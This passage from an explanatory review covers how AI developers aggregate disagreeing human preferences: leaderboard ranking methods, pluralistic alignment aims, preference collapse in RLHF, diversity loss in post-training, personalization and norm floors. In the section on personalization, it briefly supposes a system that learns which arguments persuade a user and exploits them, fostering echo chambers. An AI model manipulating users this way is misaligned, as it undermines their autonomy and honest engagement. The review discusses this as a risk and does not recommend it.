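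A system can also use prompt-specific scores to send each prompt to the model that should do best. If 30% of prompts are about coding, a system that uses X for those and Y for the rest would beat Y 56% of the time and X 57% of the time, counting it as a tie when the system picks the same model it is compared with. A system of this kind built by Frick and colleagues took first place on Arena in January 2025, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. If average cost is capped, the best policy may choose between models at random for a given prompt.

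### Voting over tasks and lotteries over models

Social choice theory offers other ways to combine results, such as treating each task as a voter and the ranking of models on that task as its ballot. This avoids putting different measures, such as test scores and human votes, on a common scale. But it ignores how large each win is, and the result depends on how the designer divides up the tasks. If X wins coding and Y wins general prompts, they tie. If the designer splits coding into websites and databases, and X wins both, X leads by two to one.

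Rankings by task can form a cycle, just as people's votes can. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z on coding; Y, Z, X on writing; and Z, X, Y on mathematics. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two tasks to one. A maximal lottery selects each model with probability one third.

The lottery is also robust to near-duplicate models. Suppose the company behind X releases an almost identical copy.

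| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Lottery after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 50% | 1/3, shared with the copy |
| Y | 50% | 44% | 1/3 |
| Z | 50% | 56% | 1/3 |

Adding the copy puts Z first on average win rate, because Z now has two opponents it usually beats. Giving each pair equal weight, as Arena does, wouldn't prevent this. The lottery only divides X's one-third share between the two versions.

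This lottery doesn't solve the separate problem of near-duplicate tasks. If the designer adds two more coding tasks with the same ranking, X beats Y by four tasks to one and Z by three to two, so the lottery picks X every time. Arena's cap on repeated prompts helps with exact copies but can miss paraphrases. A designer could instead give similar prompts less weight, as Procaccia and colleagues do for similar responses. But if many people ask the same question, that may be a good reason to give it more weight.

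A lottery can handle duplicate tasks if one player picks a model and an imaginary opponent picks the task weights that make that choice look worst. In the original example with X and Y, the opponent gives coding a weight of one third and the player picks each model half the time. Extra coding prompts change nothing, because the opponent could already give coding any weight. However, the result is an exact tie, which doesn't help a buyer with mostly coding prompts. With absolute scores, such as the share of problems solved, the opponent would put all the weight on a task that every model fails, so one broken test could decide the ranking.

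### One number or a breakdown

The best argument for a single rating is that a buyer usually has to choose one model, and ratings in small categories are too noisy to help with that choice. Of 1,000 votes between X and Y, about six would concern SQL, and the margin of error on six votes is around 40 percentage points. A leaderboard with dozens of categories also gives every company a good chance of coming first in one of them by luck.

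The usual reply is that publishers should release the breakdown and let users set the weights. Jung and colleagues built a tool that sorts Arena's prompts into categories and updates the ranking as the user changes how much each category counts. In their study, ten practitioners used it to explore how rankings changed with their own needs, but a study of that size can't show whether the tool helps people choose better models.

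A total can be precise even when some of its parts are not, so noise in small categories is a weaker objection to reweighting than it seems. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 votes between X and Y are about coding. With the original weights, X's share is 49%, with a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points. For a buyer with 60% coding prompts, X's share is 58%, with a margin of 3.4 points. Reweighting puts X ahead instead of Y, with little loss of precision. It works less well for someone who only needs SQL, because they would have to rely on predictions from similar prompts.

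Most visitors will probably never change the weights, so the publisher's default still matters. For close pairs, a leaderboard could also report the weights at which the order flips, for example when a third of prompts are about coding. Buyers may not know exactly what share of their prompts will be about coding, but they can often tell whether it will be more than a third.

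## What a system should do with recorded disagreement

Even a perfect record of disagreement doesn't determine how a system should answer. Suppose a college knows that 80% of students prefer answer N, which omits the grant, to answer G, which explains it. Its chatbot could always omit the grant, always explain it, explain it to one student in five at random, or ask about the student's income first.

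### Covering, following and matching views

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims for a system whose users disagree:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a culture or a political philosophy.
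- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it.

They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

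An Overton answer would set out all three views. To test it, researchers need a list of views that people hold or consider defensible. They can then measure coverage, the fraction of listed views that the answer includes, and validity, the fraction of the answer's views that are on the list. An answer that offered a broad expansion, exemptions and a total ban on cars, which nobody in this city wants, would score two thirds on both. Coverage alone would not penalize the answer for including the ban. Sorensen and colleagues also warn about false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has.

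A steerable system might be instructed to put access for people with limited mobility first. Researchers can then test whether its answer follows that priority. If the instruction names a group instead, they need to know what the group's members think. Suppose 60% of residents with limited mobility want exemptions and 20% hold each of the other two views. A model whose answers match the views of the whole city is off by 30 percentage points for this group, measured by total variation. If told to answer as one of these residents, the model might choose exemptions every time, and would then be off by 40 points. The instruction would have moved its answers in the right direction, but so far that they stereotyped the group.

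Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers should match the 50/30/20 split. A model whose answers split 50/50/0 and one whose answers split 30/50/20 are both off by 20 points, but the first never gives the view held by a fifth of the city. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall error.

Matching a population's distribution of views suits a researcher who wants to simulate that population, for instance to try out survey questions, but it is harder to defend as an aim for a general chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a chatbot would repeat harmful views as often as people hold them, that nobody has said which population ChatGPT should match, and that randomness is unwelcome in settings like customer support.

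Wu and Bodhwani's review covers 70 works, of which 29 specify both an aim and the people whose judgments define success. Some of the 29 pursue several aims or compare several populations, so the review counts them as 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. One of the four, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a group of specialized models and another model to summarize their answers. All four Overton entries take their views from a whole population, so none tests whether a system covers the range of opinion within a particular country or group. The counts depend on the review's selection rules and don't show which aim works best.

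### Answering strategies in the grant example

The grant example shows how much the choice of strategy matters when everyone's preferences are known.

| Strategy | High-income students' utility | Low-income students' utility | Average utility | Students who get the response they like least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always N | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Always G | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 80% |
| N 80% of the time, G 20% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 32% |
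| Each student's own favourite | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0% |

Sampling matches the population's first choices exactly, but it serves individual students badly. A low-income student who asked on three separate occasions would still have only a 49% chance of ever seeing the grant explained. More students get their least favourite response than if the chatbot always gave N, because the draw has nothing to do with who is asking. Sampling also can't beat the best fixed response on average utility, in this population or any other, because its average is just a weighted average of the fixed responses' averages. The case for it has to rest on fairness, for example on the idea that a minority's view should not disappear entirely. (A maximal lottery wouldn't help here, since it picks N every time.)

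Asking the student does much better. If everyone answers truthfully, the average is 0.68, so a question about income is worth asking as long as the time and annoyance lower that average by less than 0.08. If the question took no time and annoyed no one, the chatbot would still do better than always giving G even if 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. The question should be about the student's circumstances, because someone who has never heard of the grant can't say whether they want to read about it.

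When the chatbot can't ask, it should explain the grant unless it is more than 90% sure that the student has a high income. Wrongly omitting the grant lowers a low-income student's utility by 0.90, while wrongly explaining it lowers a high-income student's utility by only 0.10. The threshold depends on these utilities, so it can't be calculated from the votes alone.

### Preference collapse

A developer who wants varied answers may not get them from ordinary training. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" for when training nearly eliminates the response a minority prefers. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, and the reward model has learned this exactly. If training only maximizes the score, the language model will always answer A.

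In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect, and it does so more when its strength $\beta$ is larger. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the trained model produces A 51% of the time when $\beta = 1$, 60% when $\beta = 0.1$, and 98% when $\beta = 0.01$.

The starting model can distort the result even when $\beta = 1$. If 80% of people prefer A, but the starting model produces B nine times as often, training turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 4 to 9, so the trained model chooses A only 31% of the time. In the small models that Xiao and colleagues tested, one of two responses sampled for the same prompt was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because a longer text has a lower probability.

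Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximizes the average of $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$. This makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the model picks that one 80% of the time. On its own, the bonus also encourages nonsense, so the practical version applies it only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. This version brought two models, both very small and now old, 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences.

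However, this method can match the reward model without matching people's preferences. With the Bradley-Terry scores from the grant example, it would give N 66% of the time, M (the brief mention) 25% and G 9%, even though no student puts M first and 20% put G first.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, instead let the developer choose how often each perspective $s$ should appear, separately from the reward. If $q(s)$ is that target, $p_0(s)$ is the frequency under ordinary training, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a new penalty for missing the target, the best solution is

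$$p(s) \propto p_0(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}$$

Suppose ordinary training would produce two views 99% and 1% of the time, and the target is an even split. Setting $\lambda = \beta$ gives 91% and 9%, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the split closer to even. The method changes how often each view appears but not the relative probabilities of responses that express the same view, so the model keeps what it learned about expressing each view well.

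One AI judge identifies the prompts the target applies to, and another rates the position each response takes. The method pools these ratings over many prompts, so a model could meet the target overall while giving one-sided answers on each topic. The method has so far had only a preliminary test with two settings, in which the mix of views moved closer to the target.

The most detailed recent measurements suggest that reward optimization is only part of the problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over 15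 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate answers from two other AI models, before any preference training. Versions that skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. The Think version's diversity rose slightly during reinforcement learning, even though that stage had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

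On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity. Some loss of diversity is welcome because it removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. PRISM has no answer key, so nobody can divide its loss this way. These figures also don't show how varied the answers should be, because a base model's output isn't a survey of anyone's views.

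Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on story writing. The tuned versions wrote much less varied stories than the base versions, and the larger tuned models' stories generally varied less than the smaller ones'.

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily ask for another view. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training copies of three models on everyday dilemmas, some to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism versus collectivism, and others to favour the opposite side. In supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which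 answer matched the requested view.

This loss was largely reversible. By the end of training, Llama-3.1 could follow instructions to answer for both sides on almost no questions. After brief training on recognizing each side's answers, it could do so on more than 90% of questions, and it mostly kept its default. The recognition exercises resembled the test instructions, which may have helped. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what such training can do but doesn't measure how steerable commercial chatbots are.

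### Personalizing instead of aggregating

Since the best strategy in the grant example gives each student their own favourite, developers might conclude that they should stop aggregating preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, because a model trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail gets a poor fit on all three. Adapting to such people need not make the model worse for others. Developers can infer a person's reward function from a few choices or put their stated preferences in the prompt.

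The obvious risk is an echo chamber. A system that learns which opinions a user enjoys can supply more of them, and one that learns which arguments persuade the user can exploit those arguments. Such a system could also make people so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them.

Gârbacea replies that aggregation narrows debate too, and cites a study in which extensive use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. A personalized system could also guarantee that users see some views other than their own, which many users say they want. But a developer would have to choose how many to show, and users who dislike opposing views may well rate the system lower for showing them.

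Personalization can't replace aggregation entirely, because every new user gets some default and somebody has to limit what users can change. Past behaviour can also mislead. The chatbot would treat a student who has always skipped messages about financial aid as preferring N, even if the student skipped them because they assumed they wouldn't qualify. Personalization also doesn't show that a system represents a divided population. As Wu and Bodhwani note, predicting what one user wants differs from covering or matching the views of many.

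### Norms that no vote overrides

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to serving harmful preferences, whether pooled or personal. They want a floor of norms that neither a majority nor an individual user can lower. They argue that a system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It may not break these constraints to get a better result. For example, it can't exaggerate a treatment's benefits to persuade a patient to take it, even if the lie would help. Above the floor, it can adapt to local customs and to legitimate differences in values, such as how much weight to give family obligations.

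Their main evidence is that very large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in surveys, majorities in much of the Middle East and Africa oppose accepting homosexuality. Some of the other evidence is weaker. They report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say getting a job through connections is common, but people can report a practice without approving of it.

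Critics can object that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be tested without relying on public opinion: accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the floor can exclude. Evidence can refute the claim that hitting children does no harm, but it can't settle whether parents have a right to do it, and physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A developer who wanted a chatbot never to endorse such punishment would probably have to add a norm about children's rights, which has no such external test.

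The floor gives a clearer answer in the grant example. The student's goal is to pay for college, so a response that leaves out money they could receive is not competent, no matter how the other students vote.

### Who sets the norms, and whether preferences are the right target

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that everyone affected by a system should have a say at each stage of its development, including a say in whether to build it, what data to collect and what goal to train it for. The paper mentions two existing efforts. The Democracy Levels Framework grades how much control the public has, from minimal consultation upwards, and alignment assemblies bring people together to deliberate about AI.

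Any such process needs members and a voting rule, and choosing them is another aggregation problem. The paper proposes that each group's weight also be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, but somebody would still have to choose the council. Kazeev and Phan add that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, so a legitimate process doesn't guarantee a good result. The present arrangement, in which a few people at each company decide, doesn't guarantee one either, and it gives the public much less chance to object.

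Deliberation can also change the question people answer. A high-income student who votes for the response they want for themselves will choose N. The same student might choose G if asked what the chatbot should tell everyone, because reading about the grant is a small inconvenience for them and could help others a lot.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field often confuses three different judgments: what is good for the person judging, what is best all things considered, and whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness. Annotators in RLHF usually make the third kind, and majority voting may be a poor way to combine such judgments. If most annotators don't recognize an antisemitic trope, the majority will label it harmless. The people it targets are more likely to know what it means, which is a reason to give their judgments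 extra weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that preferences are evidence about people's values and should not be the target of alignment. People form preferences from their values and circumstances, and preferences change when these do. They would align each system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard personal choices to them, and refuses to help them hurt others.

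But people may fail to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, and letting groups run separate systems when doing so barely affects outsiders. They also expect people to agree more easily on a few norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. These replies leave a lot of power with whoever imagines the negotiation, and they help least with systems that can seriously harm outsiders. Kazeev and Phan also object that negotiators with harmful values could write those values into the norms.

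Even if this critique is right, an accurate record of disagreement is still useful, because negotiators who saw only the average vote would not know that a fifth of students need the grant.

### Fact, safety, taste and value

How much a vote should count depends on what the question is about.

| Question | What a split vote tells a developer | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of South Africa? | Some people are misinformed | The correct answer |
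| How can I make a dangerous poison? | People differ over how much risk to accept | A common safety rule |
| Should this answer use a list? | Tastes differ | Whatever this user likes |
| Should the city expand car-free streets? | Values and interests differ | The main views, with their support |
| How can I pay for college? | Needs differ | A question about the student's circumstances |

If 30% of a population believed a false claim about vaccines, a chatbot that matched the population would repeat the claim 30% of the time. A chatbot should report that figure only if a user asks what people believe. Gârbacea and Kazeev and Phan agree on this much, despite their different starting points. Both would let users choose tone and format, but not the facts.

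Safety is less clear-cut. In the MultiPref dataset, many disagreements were about whether or how to refuse a request. No measurement can determine how much risk is acceptable, and an individual user's preference can't settle it either, because the people at risk may not be the ones using the system. Negotiated norms, or extra weight for those most exposed to harm, seem most appropriate here.

Many questions mix these categories. How many injuries car-free streets would prevent is a question of fact. How to weigh those injuries against longer journeys for residents with limited mobility is a question of value, and whether to explain this in two sentences or ten is a matter of taste. A chatbot could give every resident the same evidence, describe all three positions and how many people hold each, and let each resident choose the length.
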